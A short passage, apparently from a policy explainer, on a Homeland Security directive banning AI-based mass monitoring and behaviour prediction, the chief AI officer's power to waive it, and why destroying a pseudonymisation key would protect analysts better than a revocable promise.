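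A Department of Homeland Security directive comes closer, though it covers AI surveillance in general and not staff specifically. In force since September 2026, it bars using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals, or for predicting their emotional state or future behaviour, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. The department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including this ban. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". A pooled count of openings by rank is unlikely to fall under the ban, but a model that predicted which analysts would become careless might.

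A promise to analysts would have the same weakness if managers could cancel it after a failure. Destroying the key that links codes to names would protect analysts better, because nobody could reverse that later.
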